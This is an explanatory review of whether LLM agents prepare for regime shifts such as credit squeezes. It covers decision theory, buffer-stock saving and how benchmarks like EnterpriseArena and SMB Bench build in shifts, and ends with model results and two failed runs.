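# Do LLM agents prepare for regime changes before they happen?

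## What does it mean to plan for a change before it happens?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is such a model working over many steps. It reads a description of its situation, acts through a tool (such as a search, a purchase order or a request to a bank), reads the result and acts again. The agent's harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and usually some memory between steps. Some of the jobs people would like to hand to agents, such as running a shop or a company's finances, last for months or years. Conditions change over that time, for example when demand falls, credit tightens or a port closes.

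An environment is non-stationary if its rules or probabilities change over time. These changes often divide time into distinct periods. For a few years, for example, loans are cheap and most borrowers repay them, and then for a year or so neither is true. A period in which the rules that generate events stay roughly the same is a regime, and a change from one regime to the next, such as a downturn, is a regime shift.

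*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts LLM agents in charge of a simulated consumer lender that runs into a credit squeeze. The firm starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, and the simulation runs for 132 months. Each month the agent chooses one action. It can close the books to get an accurate view of the firm, ask for outside money, or let the month pass. If cash drops below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Around months 40 to 60, outside conditions turn from favourable to adverse. *Procedural Graphs* (2026), which uses the same simulator, counts three successive crises over the full run. Money that the agent raises arrives one to six months after the request. This delay between an action and its effect is called the lead time.

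A lender can respond to the squeeze in several ways, and people call most of them "planning ahead". Anticipation means changing behaviour before the shift because of evidence that it is coming. For example, the lender raises money in month 35 because missed payments and interest rates are rising. Precaution means keeping a reserve at all times because a squeeze might come, without evidence about when. The reserve, which can be cash, stock or spare capacity, is called a buffer. Detection means noticing that the regime has changed, and adaptation means changing behaviour after the shift, once its effects are visible. An agent can detect a squeeze and still lend as before. It can also adapt without detecting the change, for instance by following a rule to cut spending whenever cash falls.

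Anticipation and precaution can look identical just before a crisis, since both leave the firm with plenty of cash. The two finance professionals who played the lender simulation as a human comparison built up cash aggressively in the first 20 months. Han and colleagues describe this as anticipating the transition, but under the definitions used here it looks more like precaution, because the market-analysis tool returned only past data and the squeeze was still about two years away.

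### Four kinds of shift

What a sensible agent should do depends on what anyone in its position could know beforehand.

Some changes are announced in advance. For example, a port authority might give notice that the harbour will close on 1 June. The rational response is to count backwards from that date. If a shipment takes six weeks, the goods have to leave by 20 April. Because everybody knows the date, there is no reason to hold a large stock all year to guard against the closure.

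Other shifts are unannounced but follow a pattern that shows up in past data. For example, sales drop every January, or a supplier runs late in every second quarter. An agent has to estimate the pattern from that data and act on it before the next shift. This requires memory and enough history to tell a pattern from a coincidence. Even a very good agent will probably be unprepared for the first January drop, but it should be prepared for the fourth.

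Recessions and credit squeezes are probable over a long enough period, but their dates are usually unknown. The rational response is to take precautions and watch for signals that would justify doing more. The right amount and type of precaution depend on how long and how frequent bad periods tend to be. *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains* cites a 2006 analysis by Tomlin of three strategies for a firm whose supplier may fail: holding extra inventory, using a second supplier, or accepting the risk. The best strategy changes as disruptions become longer or more frequent, so an agent that holds no extra stock may have judged correctly.

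Finally, some shifts have no warning signs in the past or present. No specific preparation for these is rational, because the agent can't know what to prepare for. It can keep some general slack and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, but it mostly has to rely on detecting the shift quickly and adapting. It would be unfair to mark an agent down for failing to foresee such a shift, since it could only have been ready by luck.

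These classes describe what a planner knows about an event, so the same event can belong to different classes for different planners or at different times. In the lender simulation, the economy follows one fixed path that Han and colleagues derived from historical data, so the designers know when the squeeze will come. They replaced the calendar dates with anonymous labels so that a model could not recognise a period such as COVID-19 from its training text. For the agent, the squeeze is therefore a probable event at an unknown date. A credible warning in month 38 would make it close to an announced event.

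### A model with two regimes

A small formal model captures the probable-but-undated case. The world is in one of two regimes, good or bad. Each month a good regime turns bad with a fixed probability p, and a bad one turns good with a fixed probability q, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot see the regime. It sees monthly observations (sales, missed payments, its own cash), chooses an action and receives a reward. Its aim is to maximise the expected sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that gives later months slightly less weight:

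E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Preparation is rational because the agent is maximising its total reward over many months. An agent that maximised only this month's reward would never hold a reserve, because idle cash earns less than invested cash. But if running out of cash ends the game, the agent loses all later rewards, so a unit of spare cash can be worth far more than the interest it forgoes.

Choi, Yeung and Zhang named this structure a hidden-mode Markov decision process in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (1999). A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Choi and colleagues assume a handful of such processes, one per "mode", with fixed probabilities of switching between them. Their running example is a lift controller that faces a morning rush, an evening rush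 and quiet hours, and has to infer which of these periods it is in from the incoming calls.

The restriction to a few modes reduces the number of parameters to learn. For M modes, N states and K actions, a general model with hidden states needs M²N²K parameters, while the hidden-mode version needs N²MK + M². In their traffic-light test problem, which has three modes, eight states and two actions, the hidden-mode model needs 393 parameters and the general model needs 1,152. As a result, their method learned an accurate model from less data. The method covers only learning the model; *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) addresses how to choose actions in it. According to the 1999 paper, learning in a changing environment is impossible if the changes have no regularity.

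One assumption is that the modes switch independently of what the agent does. That suits a small lender, which cannot cause a credit squeeze, but it would not suit a bank large enough to move the market. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) calls the independent case passive non-stationarity and notes that many earlier methods handle only this case.

*Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026) describes a more general version, in which rewards and the effects of actions may change at every step, so the best policy also changes over time. It uses the term "regime uncertainty" to mean that the same observation can call for different actions depending on how the environment has been responding. A lender with five months of cash may be comfortable in one regime and close to failure in another.

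Since the agent cannot see the regime, it has to carry a belief about it. Let b be the probability it assigns to the bad regime. Before next month's figures arrive, that probability becomes

b·(1 − q) + (1 − b)·p

and the figures then push it up or down by Bayes' rule. Suppose p is 0.05 and q is 1/6, and suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that an unusual number of borrowers miss payments in 60% of bad months and in 10% of good ones. A lender that was certain of good times starts the next month at 5%. One month of many missed payments takes the belief to 24%, a second to 65% and a third to 88%. So even an agent that reasons perfectly may need three months to be fairly sure, and it has been losing money in the meantime.

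For a model this small, anyone who knows the true probabilities can compute the best possible policy. Researchers can compare an agent's result with that of a reference policy, such as this one, a fixed rule or a human player.

### A reserve in numbers

Suppose a firm earns 1 a month in good times and loses 2 a month in bad times. Good phases last 20 months on average and bad ones 6. Over a typical cycle the firm earns 20 and loses 12, for an average profit of about 0.31 a month, but it can still fail in any single downturn.

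The probability that a downturn lasts more than n months is (5/6)ⁿ. If the owners will accept at most a 5% risk of ruin in one downturn, the firm needs enough cash to cover its losses for n months, where n is the smallest number for which (5/6)ⁿ is below 0.05. The probability is 5.4% for 16 months and 4.5% for 17, so the firm needs to cover 17 months. At a loss of 2 a month, that requires a reserve of 34.

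Saving 34 at 1 a month takes 34 good months. The probability that a good phase lasts that long is 0.95³⁴, or about 17%. Results for other risk limits follow.

| Accepted risk of ruin in one downturn | Months of cover | Reserve | Chance that a good phase lasts long enough to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 18 | 40% |
| 10% | 13 | 26 | 26% |
| 5% | 17 | 34 | 17% |
| 1% | 26 | 52 | 7% |

The firm can't expect to meet any limit in the table from its own savings before the first downturn. It has to start saving at once, and it probably has to raise outside money as well. Starting at once matters a good deal even when the target is out of reach. A firm that begins with nothing and saves every unit from the first month runs out of cash in its first downturn about 39% of the time. If it pays out its earnings for a year before it starts saving, it runs out about 67% of the time. During that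 year, the owners see no sign that they have made a mistake.

If the firm waits for the downturn before raising money, it still needs a reserve to cover the delay. Suppose it takes three bad months to be fairly sure of the regime, as in the belief example, and the money then takes up to six more months to arrive, as in the lender simulation. The firm has to survive up to nine months at a loss of 2 a month, which takes a reserve of 18. That is more than half the size of the reserve that waiting was supposed to replace.

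The request may also fail. Han and colleagues make the chance of success depend on market conditions and the state of the firm, so a squeeze lowers the odds when the firm most needs the money. A successful request brings in only 70% to 100% of the sum asked for. To be sure of getting 34 from a successful request, the firm would have to ask for about 49, and it would have to ask before it appears to need the money.

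The 5% applies to one downturn. Over 132 months this firm would go through about five, and a separate 4.5% risk in each gives it roughly a one in five chance of failing at some point. Even that estimate assumes the reserve is full again before each downturn, and the table suggests it often will not be.

### Why more is not always better

A larger cash reserve makes the firm safer, but at some point the firm is paying more for safety than survival is worth to it. If the reserve of 34 could earn 1% a month in the business, keeping it idle costs 0.34 a month, slightly more than the firm's average profit. Lowering the risk limit from 5% to 1% adds another 18 to the reserve.

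Economists first worked this out for households. Carroll (1996), in *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis*, described consumers who face serious income uncertainty but would rather spend now than later. Uncertainty leads them to save and impatience leads them to spend, so they keep a buffer of limited size. Carroll (2004), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, proved what had previously been shown only in simulations. In his model, a consumer spends some of their cash, earns interest on the rest and receives an uncertain income, which has a small probability of being zero in any period (0.5% in the baseline). Because a run of zero-income periods is always possible, the consumer never spends everything.

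The consumer has a unique target for the ratio of cash to normal income. Below the target, the consumer saves and cash tends to rise, while above it the consumer spends freely and cash tends to fall. An agent that keeps hoarding above its target makes the same kind of error as one that spends below it, but the error is much harder to see because the loss is missed growth. The target depends on risk, patience and the return on cash, so nobody can call a given buffer too large without knowing these.

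*Market Timing, Investment, and Risk Management* (Bolton, Chen and Wang, 2013) applies a closely related model to firms whose financing conditions change at random. It finds that a firm should issue shares in good times even if it doesn't need the money immediately, and should cut investment and payouts in bad times. It also finds that adjusting in anticipation of a financial crisis can smooth out a substantial part of the crisis's real effects. The lender should likewise raise funds when they are easy to get, even if it doesn't need them yet.

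### Acting on a single warning

Responding to a warning about one particular event is a simpler problem than holding a reserve against a standing risk, and weather forecasters have a standard rule for it. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains the rule for a user who can pay C to avoid a loss L. If the event has probability q, doing nothing costs q·L on average, while acting always costs C. So the user should act when q·L > C, or equivalently when q > C/L.

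Suppose a port closure would cost a retailer 100 in lost sales, and bringing in stock early costs 20. The retailer should prepare if the chance of closure is above 20%. At 10%, preparing for ten such warnings would cost 200 and avoid, on average, one loss of 100. The threshold differs widely between users. Richardson cites estimates of 12.5% for gritting winter roads and 3% for drying raisins, where even a very unlikely threat justifies preparing. We therefore can't judge an agent's response to a warning from the probability alone. The agent needs a reliable probability, and it needs to know, or be able to work out, what preparation costs and what it would save.

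The rule minimises average expense, which assumes the user can survive every loss and average it out over many occasions. That is the wrong objective when a single bad outcome can bankrupt the firm. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through an example with 30 forecasts of an event that happens one time in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The warning system should raise false alarms on 8% of the occasions when nothing happens if the goal is to minimise the average loss, but on 23% if the goal is to minimise the size of the rare, very large losses. On the curve he assumes for the forecaster's skill, that change raises the share of events caught from under half to about three quarters. A cautious agent near ruin may therefore be right to act on warnings that a rich one should ignore.

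The simple rule also leaves out the option to wait. Forecasts usually improve as the date approaches, so waiting has some value until the last moment when preparation can still take effect. In *Preparing for Disruptions Through Early Detection*, Sheffi adds "detection lead time", the warning time in which a company can still prepare, to the usual measures of likelihood and impact. The usefulness of a warning depends on how this time compares with the time the action takes. A two-month warning of a squeeze helps little if a lender's funds may take six months to arrive, but it helps a great deal if the lender has a credit line it can draw on tomorrow.

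### Learning rules that look ahead

The calculations so far take the probabilities as given. An agent mostly has to learn them, and the usual ways of learning look backwards.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy through trial and reward. Methods that adjust a policy after each new batch of experience suffer what they call performance lag: the policy suits the world as it was. Their alternative estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past period, fits a curve through those estimates, and picks the policy with the best forecast for the next period. With a straight line through three past periods, the forecast is

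−⅔·J₁ + ⅓·J₂ + 4⁄3·J₃

where J is the performance in each period. A policy that would have scored 10, 10 and 10 gets a forecast of 10. One that would have scored 5, 7 and 9 gets 11, and wins, although it was worse every time. The negative weight on the oldest period looks odd at first, but no method that uses only positive weights could see the rising trend.

In simulations of insulin dosing, product recommendation and pursuit of a moving target, the method held up better than two adaptive baselines as the pace of change increased, though for insulin this was true only of the variant built to cope with noisy estimates. The method assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly, without abrupt jumps. A credit squeeze that arrives within a month or two breaks that assumption. If the lender extrapolated the trend in month 39, it would conclude that things are going well.

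Prospective learning addresses the same problem more broadly. The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, objected that machine learning tends to assume either that the future will resemble the past or that it will change in the worst possible way for the learner, when most real futures are partly predictable. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, formalized the problem by defining a learner that outputs a sequence of predictors, one for each future moment, and is scored by its average error over the future.

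Their simplest case of predictable change is a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time on odd days and 80% on even days. A learner that pools all the data estimates a 50% chance of heads and is wrong half the time. One that takes the date into account is wrong only 20% of the time, the lowest possible error rate. The general remedy is to give the learner the time as an extra input. De Silva and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the process, such a learner converges to the lowest achievable error, and that on some processes learners that ignore time do no better than chance. In one experiment, the task switched every 20 steps. The conventional methods' errors jumped at the switches, while the time-aware learner's errors had almost stopped jumping by the later stages. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) extends the framework from prediction to decisions and reports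 preliminary results on a foraging task.

These methods retrain a model as data comes in. An LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it can keep what it learns about a pattern only in its notes and its context. The theory still shows what can be learned. De Silva and colleagues note that when a process switches back and forth at random and settles into a long-run average, even a perfect learner can't predict its state in the far future and has an advantage only in predicting the nearer future. The two-regime firm faces such a process. The probability of bad times in exactly twelve months is about 22% if times are good today and about 27% if they are bad, while the long-run share of bad months is 23%. Knowing the current regime is therefore almost no help in forecasting a year out. Without some further signal, the firm has good reason to hold a reserve but can't predict which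 month it will need it.

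## How do researchers build a change of regime into a test?

A test of anticipation has to give the agent some signal of the coming shift. Several tests of LLM agents in changing conditions contain no such signal, so they can only measure precaution and adaptation.

### Six ways to build in a shift

One approach is to replay history with the dates removed, as Han and colleagues did in EnterpriseArena, the lender simulation described above. Its economic series, such as unemployment, interest rates and stock-market volatility, run month by month from January 2015 to December 2025. The agent could foresee the squeeze only to the extent that real managers could have foreseen it from these indicators. A replay may therefore contain useful signals, but researchers have no matching history in which the same early years led to no squeeze.

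Other simulators generate a random cycle. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, had agents run a software company for 500 simulated days in an economy with a hidden index of business conditions. The index moves towards a target that rises and falls as a sine wave:

index tomorrow = index today + η·(target − index today) + random shock

Here η sets how quickly the index returns to its target. The agent sees only past averages of the index, published with a delay. An agent that keeps good notes could work out the wave after a cycle or two, so later downturns are partly predictable. The same simulation has a rival that launches better products at random. After a minimum gap, the rival has some chance of launching a product each day, so the agent can't work out the date. The rival also copies part of the agent's improvements, so two agents may face shocks of different sizes.

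A simpler method is to script a shock. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduced SMB Bench, where an agent buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. In some runs, the cheapest supplier becomes much more likely to deliver late or cancel orders placed from day 21 onward. The agent gets no earlier sign of this, so it can only take precautions, such as splitting its orders among several suppliers, or adapt afterwards.

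A test can also use predictable drift. In the pricing task in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), the agent sets prices for up to ten products over 100 periods. Customers' price sensitivity either shifts by a constant step each period or follows a sine wave. The agent isn't told the demand formula or the pattern, but it can learn both from past sales, and only the last 50 periods count towards the score. The task can show anticipation, but a high score alone does not. If the drift is slow, an agent that always sets the price that would have been best in the previous period can also score well, because its price is only slightly wrong and small errors near the best price barely reduce profit. Researchers therefore have to check whether an agent's prices track the current optimum or the previous one.

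Researchers can also warn agents that a change may come. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a supply chain with a port and told the agents on day 11 that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing it from day 17. An update on day 15 raised the probability to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer could still build up stock on days 11 and 12. The agents have all the information they need, so the test measures how well they use a probability they are given.

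*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade and announces several events to the agents. Agents know the dates of a festival from the start, but not how much it will raise demand. They learn three days ahead that bad weather will cut the farms' output. A farm needs two days to produce beans and another to ship them, so the notice is just long enough to be useful.

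The last method is a hidden switch, which psychologists have long used in reversal tasks. A player chooses repeatedly between two options, only one of which gives a reward, and the two swap without notice. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), a study of humans and macaques, used a version in which the right option always rewards the player. The first missing reward therefore proves that the options have swapped, and the best strategy is to change to the other option immediately. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a single swap, at trial 50, to test Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments.

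Other tasks change the rule without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the player has to discover a sorting rule that later changes. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applied a stricter criterion to a reversal task with several items: after a single error, the player should also respond correctly to items it has not yet seen under the new rule. These tasks measure detection and adaptation, not preparation, because a player who switched before the first error would be guessing.

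A hidden switch becomes predictable if it follows a pattern. In one game from *LatentGym* (2026), the player has to find the best of five buttons in each of ten rounds, and the best button alternates between red and purple. The player isn't told the pattern, but an attentive one could predict the next answer after four or five rounds.

### What an informative test needs

The signal has to predict the shift early enough for a response to take effect. Researchers can check how well it predicts by fitting a simple forecasting model to everything the agent sees. If that model does no better than guessing from the long-run frequency of downturns, researchers can't reasonably expect the agent to do better.

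The researchers then need to measure what the agent did before the shift, such as the size of its reserve or the orders it placed in advance. These are better measures than survival, because an agent that didn't prepare may also survive by adapting quickly. Chen and colleagues also ask agents each week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. The forecasts show what an agent expects, but not whether it acts on that expectation.

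Even a large reserve just before a downturn may not mean that an agent was preparing for it. Suppose agent A always aims to hold 30 in reserve, while agent B holds 10 and raises it to 30 when leading indicators, such as missed payments, get worse. The indicators worsen in month 30 and the downturn begins in month 40. Both agents hold 30 in month 39, and both survive the downturn. B's reserve has risen since month 30, but that is weak evidence that B responded to the indicators, because A's reserve could have risen to its target in the same months if A started with almost no cash.

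Both agents then run in a second world, where the indicators stay healthy and no downturn comes. In month 39, A again holds 30, but B holds 10. A's holding is the same in both worlds, while B's differs by 20, and that difference is the evidence of anticipation. It doesn't make B the better agent, because in a downturn without warning signs B would enter with 10 and might fail where A survives. Researchers could add that case as a third world and a false alarm as a fourth. In the false alarm, B would raise its holding to 30 and no downturn would follow, but the decision would still be right given what B could see.

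The typhoon study comes closest to this design. Joo and colleagues ran the same supply chain with and without warnings, keeping the probability of a closure at 50% both times. Only the information differs, so they can attribute a change in orders to the warning. CoffeeBench has no version without the festival, so an agent that holds a large stock just before the festival could be responding to the announcement, or it could stock that much anyway.

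Reference policies show how much an agent could have gained. Ideally, one reference has no foresight and another has perfect foresight. SMB Bench includes both, plus a third in between:

- A fixed buying rule uses the last 14 days of sales, current stock, booked orders and today's prices, and never changes when conditions do.
- A scripted expert follows good wholesale practice, using only records that the agent could also see.
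- A solver knows the future and plans again every day.

The gap in performance between the expert and the solver roughly indicates how much foresight helps, although some of the gap may come from other weaknesses in the expert's rules.

A simple baseline can also have information that the agents lack. The rule-based baseline in CEO-Bench makes no forecasts, but Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random draws) used for the agents. It also places its advertising using the simulator's own table of which channels work best, which the agents have to discover. An agent may therefore fall short of this baseline because it started with less information.

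The last requirement is enough runs, because the same model can behave quite differently from one run to the next. If the reserves in the example above varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15, three runs per world would give B's difference of 20 a standard error of about 12, which is too large to rule out chance. Ten runs per world would reduce the standard error to about 7. Survival carries even less information per run. If two equally good agents each survive half the time and each get five runs, the number Han and colleagues used per model, one will survive at least three more runs than the other about 11% of the time.

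Repeating a run shows how much an agent's behavior varies, but it doesn't add new shifts. The three runs per model in CEO-Bench share one seed, and every run of EnterpriseArena goes through the same economic history. By contrast, EconEvals uses 12 instances at each level of difficulty, and the typhoon study uses ten paths of customer demand. The typhoon agents face each path both with and without warnings, so comparing the two results removes much of the noise from demand.

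### Twin worlds that start out identical

SMB Bench also has comparison worlds, but for a different purpose. Each of its six businesses exists in three versions: a normal one, one in which customers order less after failed deliveries, and one with both this customer behaviour and the supplier shock. Bansal and colleagues deliberately made everything the agent can see on day 0 identical in all three, so that it could not guess its version from the opening records.

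This design tests learning well. If an agent changes its purchases after day 21 only in the version with the shock, it has probably noticed the supplier's decline. The design can't test foresight, because nothing the agent sees before day 21 indicates that the shock is coming. Agent B would correctly hold 10 in both worlds on day 20. A test of anticipation needs signals that differ between the two worlds before the conditions do.

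### Remembered history

A language model's training data may also cover the events in the test. The economic values that Han and colleagues kept can identify a period even without dates. In one of their logs, the agent's first check of the market returns a two-year US Treasury yield of 0.55%. A model that could match this figure to January 2015 could also use its training data to anticipate the pandemic around month 62. It might then raise money in time without using any warning signs.

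This kind of contamination makes success harder to interpret than failure. An agent that prepares for the squeeze may have recognised the period, but an agent that runs out of cash has not benefited from any memory of it. One way to test for recognition is to show the model the undated series outside the simulation and ask which years they come from. An agent may fairly use general knowledge, such as that typhoons close ports and festivals raise demand, because a human manager would know it too.

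Invented worlds are absent from training data at first, but they can leak into it too. CEO-Bench and CoffeeBench have both published records of their agents' runs, which future models may see in training. Unlike a historical replay, both benchmarks can generate new worlds from new seeds.

### Survival scores and cost scores

The same behaviour can look prudent or wasteful depending on how it is scored. If idle cash again costs 1% a month, holding an extra 20 costs agent A 20 over 100 quiet months. A score based only on survival leaves out this cost, so it favours the agent that hoards the most.

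In EnterpriseArena, an agent that goes bankrupt scores zero. A survivor scores five times its last year's revenue, plus its cash, minus $5,000 for each tool use. Cash raised by selling shares counts in full, and the formula deducts nothing for the shares sold. An agent could therefore do well by selling shares whenever possible, without forecasting anything. The main limit is that each successful sale cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter.

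The typhoon study scores agents on cost, charging 0.5 a day for each unit in stock and 1.0 a day for each unit of unmet demand. No firm can go bankrupt. Holding six extra units for ten days costs 30, whether or not the port closes. This penalises hoarding, but it also penalises caution that would be sensible for a firm close to ruin. Researchers could avoid both rewarding hoarding and penalising sensible caution by reporting how often an agent survives a regime change alongside what its reserve costs when no change comes.

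| Benchmark | Kind of shift | What the agent can know beforehand | Comparison world | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, Han and colleagues | Replayed history | Past indicators without dates | None | Whether agents build a reserve, but not whether a signal prompted it |
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | Noisy economic cycle, random rival launches | Delayed averages of the economic index | One without the rival, none without the cycle | Planning in changing conditions, and anticipation only indirectly |
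| SMB Bench, Bansal and colleagues | Scripted supplier shock | Nothing about the shock | Same business without the shock | Precaution, learning and adaptation |
| EconEvals pricing, Fish and colleagues | Predictable drift | Past prices, sales and profits | None, but the best price in each period is known | Anticipation of smooth change, if prices lead rather than follow |
| Typhoon study, Joo and colleagues | Announced event that may not happen | Its probability, updated once | Same risk without warnings | Whether a warning changes orders, and by how much |
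| CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues | Announced festival and supply shock | Festival dates but not its size, three days' notice of the shock | None | Preparation for known dates, mixed with habit |
| Alternating buttons, *LatentGym* | Hidden switch with a regular pattern | Results of earlier rounds | Games with other patterns | Anticipation of a pattern the agent has worked out |
| Reversal and card-sorting tasks | Hidden switch | Nothing about the timing | Usually only the trials before the switch | Speed of detection and adaptation |

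## Do agents build reserves before a downturn nobody announces?

Most agents in EnterpriseArena did not build reserves before an unannounced downturn. In the first version of the study, published in March 2026, Han and colleagues tested eleven models, and more than four in five runs ended in bankruptcy. They concluded that current agents largely fail to anticipate shifts in their environment. The bankruptcies are good evidence that the agents held too little cash, but much weaker evidence that they failed to anticipate a change, because many of the firms ran short of money while the outside economy was calm.

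### The rules of the simulation

The firm has $15 million in cash and about $50 million out on loan, an average of $10,000 for each of its 5,000 borrowers. It starts with no debt and 10.5 million shares worth $10 each. The agent's main objective, according to its instructions, is to keep cash positive at all times.

Each month, the agent can make up to a fixed number of tool calls to gather information before it acts. It can check the bank balance, read the firm's financial documents, look up market data or run a cash-flow forecast. The market data covers only the past, but the forecast projects the firm's balance using interest-rate and loan-growth assumptions that the agent can change. The agent can end the month by closing the books, requesting funds or passing. None of these actions directly changes how much the firm lends or spends, so the agent can prepare for a bad period only by raising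 money.

The harness wipes the conversation history every month. The agent has to record anything it needs to remember in a notepad, and its five latest notes appear at the start of the next month. Notes are free, and the score penalty for other tool calls is small. Checking the bank balance in all 132 months would cost $0.66 million.

Whether a request for funds succeeds depends on the market and on the firm. For a sale of shares, the chance of success is

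p_equity(t) × 0.75ⁿ

where p_equity depends on the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility, and n is the number of earlier successful sales. For a loan, the chance is

p_debt(t) × max(0, 1 − 1.5·max(0, L − 0.5))

where p_debt depends on interest rates and L is the firm's ratio of debt to equity. Suppose the market factor is 0.8 in both cases. A firm that has already sold shares three times has a 34% chance of selling more. A firm with a debt ratio of 0.8 has a 44% chance of getting a loan, and above a ratio of about 1.17 it has none.

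The agent learns whether a request succeeded, and receives the money if it did, after one to six months, each equally likely. A failed request therefore also delays funding. Google researchers later reran the simulation for *Procedural Graphs*, and their version rejects a new request while an earlier one is still open. A firm with a 34% chance of success per request needs about three requests on average, so at an average of 3.5 months each, it waits more than ten months for its money.

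Neither formula includes the amount requested, so as documented, a request for $100 million is as likely to succeed as one for $5 million. The rerun does describe a cap that depends on the economy and the firm's health. The final score is five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, minus the tool penalty. It doesn't account for debt or new shares, so borrowed money that the firm still holds at the end counts in full.

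### Eleven models and two professionals

Two senior finance professionals, one with more than 8 years' experience and the other with more than 14, played the same simulation with the same tools and actions. Months are numbered from 0, so a complete run ends in month 131.

| Agent | Survived | Average last month | Money raised ($M) | Average peak cash ($M) | Score ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 181.2 | 152.2 |
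| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 100.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 29.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 56.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 52.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 52.4 | 16.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 45.2 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 43.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 41.2 | 0 |
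| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 38.8 | 0 |

The agents that raised more money generally lasted longer. Part of this correlation probably exists because a firm that lasts eleven years has more time to raise money than one that fails after three.

Han and colleagues give an overall survival rate of 16%, which is the average of ten models without Gemini. The average for all eleven models is 19%, and the 26% average in their results table includes the humans. Gemini's reported survival rate of 50% is impossible with the five runs they state for each model. Its average score of 26.1 and standard deviation of 36.8 would fit two runs, one scoring about $52 million and the other zero. If Gemini did have two runs, 9 of 52 runs survived across all models, or 17%. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but Gemini's place in the table is based on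 very little data, apparently only two runs.

Qwen3.5-9B survived four of its five runs, which is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere between 28% and 99%. But luck probably doesn't explain all of its success. If every model had the same 17% chance of surviving a run, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of the ten models with five runs would survive at least four. The finding that small models can beat large ones depends heavily on Qwen3.5-9B, because the other small model survived only once.

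Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. GLM-5 averaged $29.2 million because one run scored $146 million and the other four scored nothing. Its best run beat the lower-scoring of the two human experts, who got about $131 million. That figure can be calculated from the humans' published average and standard deviation because there were only two of them.

By the same arithmetic, one of the two experts sold about $152 million of shares and borrowed another $152 million, while the other sold $110 million of shares and borrowed nothing. Both asked for large sums early enough that their cash never fell much below the initial $15 million. They averaged about three successful requests each, for roughly $69 million per request. Qwen3.5-9B averaged about four successful requests per run but got only about $24 million from each.

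The size of those requests accounts for most of the difference in score. Of the humans' $152 million, about $137 million was cash, and the revenue term implies sales of about $3 million a year, similar to the surviving Qwen3.5-9B runs. The humans raised more money and still had much of it at the end, but their lending business was not much better. Han and colleagues nonetheless describe the gap as a difference in strategic resource allocation.

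### Two failures, month by month

Han and colleagues describe two failed runs. In one, GPT-5.4 began well, making nine tool calls in month 0 and opening the firm's cash-flow statement. Over the previous year, the firm had lent $65.9 million and received only $13.8 million in repayments, while its operations had brought in just $170,000. GPT-5.4 concluded that the firm's survival depended on growing more slowly or raising capital soon.

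GPT-5.4 then ran a twelve-month forecast. The tool assumed by default that the firm lent at 6%, although the market data pointed to a rate of about 2%. GPT-5.4 noticed the mismatch but kept the default. The forecast showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million, and the model decided the firm had no immediate need for money.

GPT-5.4 passed in every month from 1 to 26, and in 15 of those months it used no tools. Passing looked right for a while, as cash climbed to $40.3 million by month 24. By month 27 the balance had dropped to $34.4 million, but the model was still using the previous month's figure of $37.4 million and identified no risk. In month 34 the firm was down to $1.9 million.

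Between months 27 and 34, the firm lost about $4.6 million a month. To be sure of outlasting a six-month wait for funds at that rate, it needed about $28 million in hand when it asked. It last had that much in month 28, so it had to ask by then, even though its balance was still nearly twice what it had started with.

The firm's cash recovered to about $15 million by month 52, and GPT-5.4 stopped checking the balance. In month 54, it reasoned that the cushion was large enough to skip the check and save tool calls. In month 57, it put the firm's cash at $10.66 million when the actual balance was $6.3 million. A month later it wrote "Cash is healthy at $6.3M, no debt" when the firm had about $550,000. Cash ran out in month 59.

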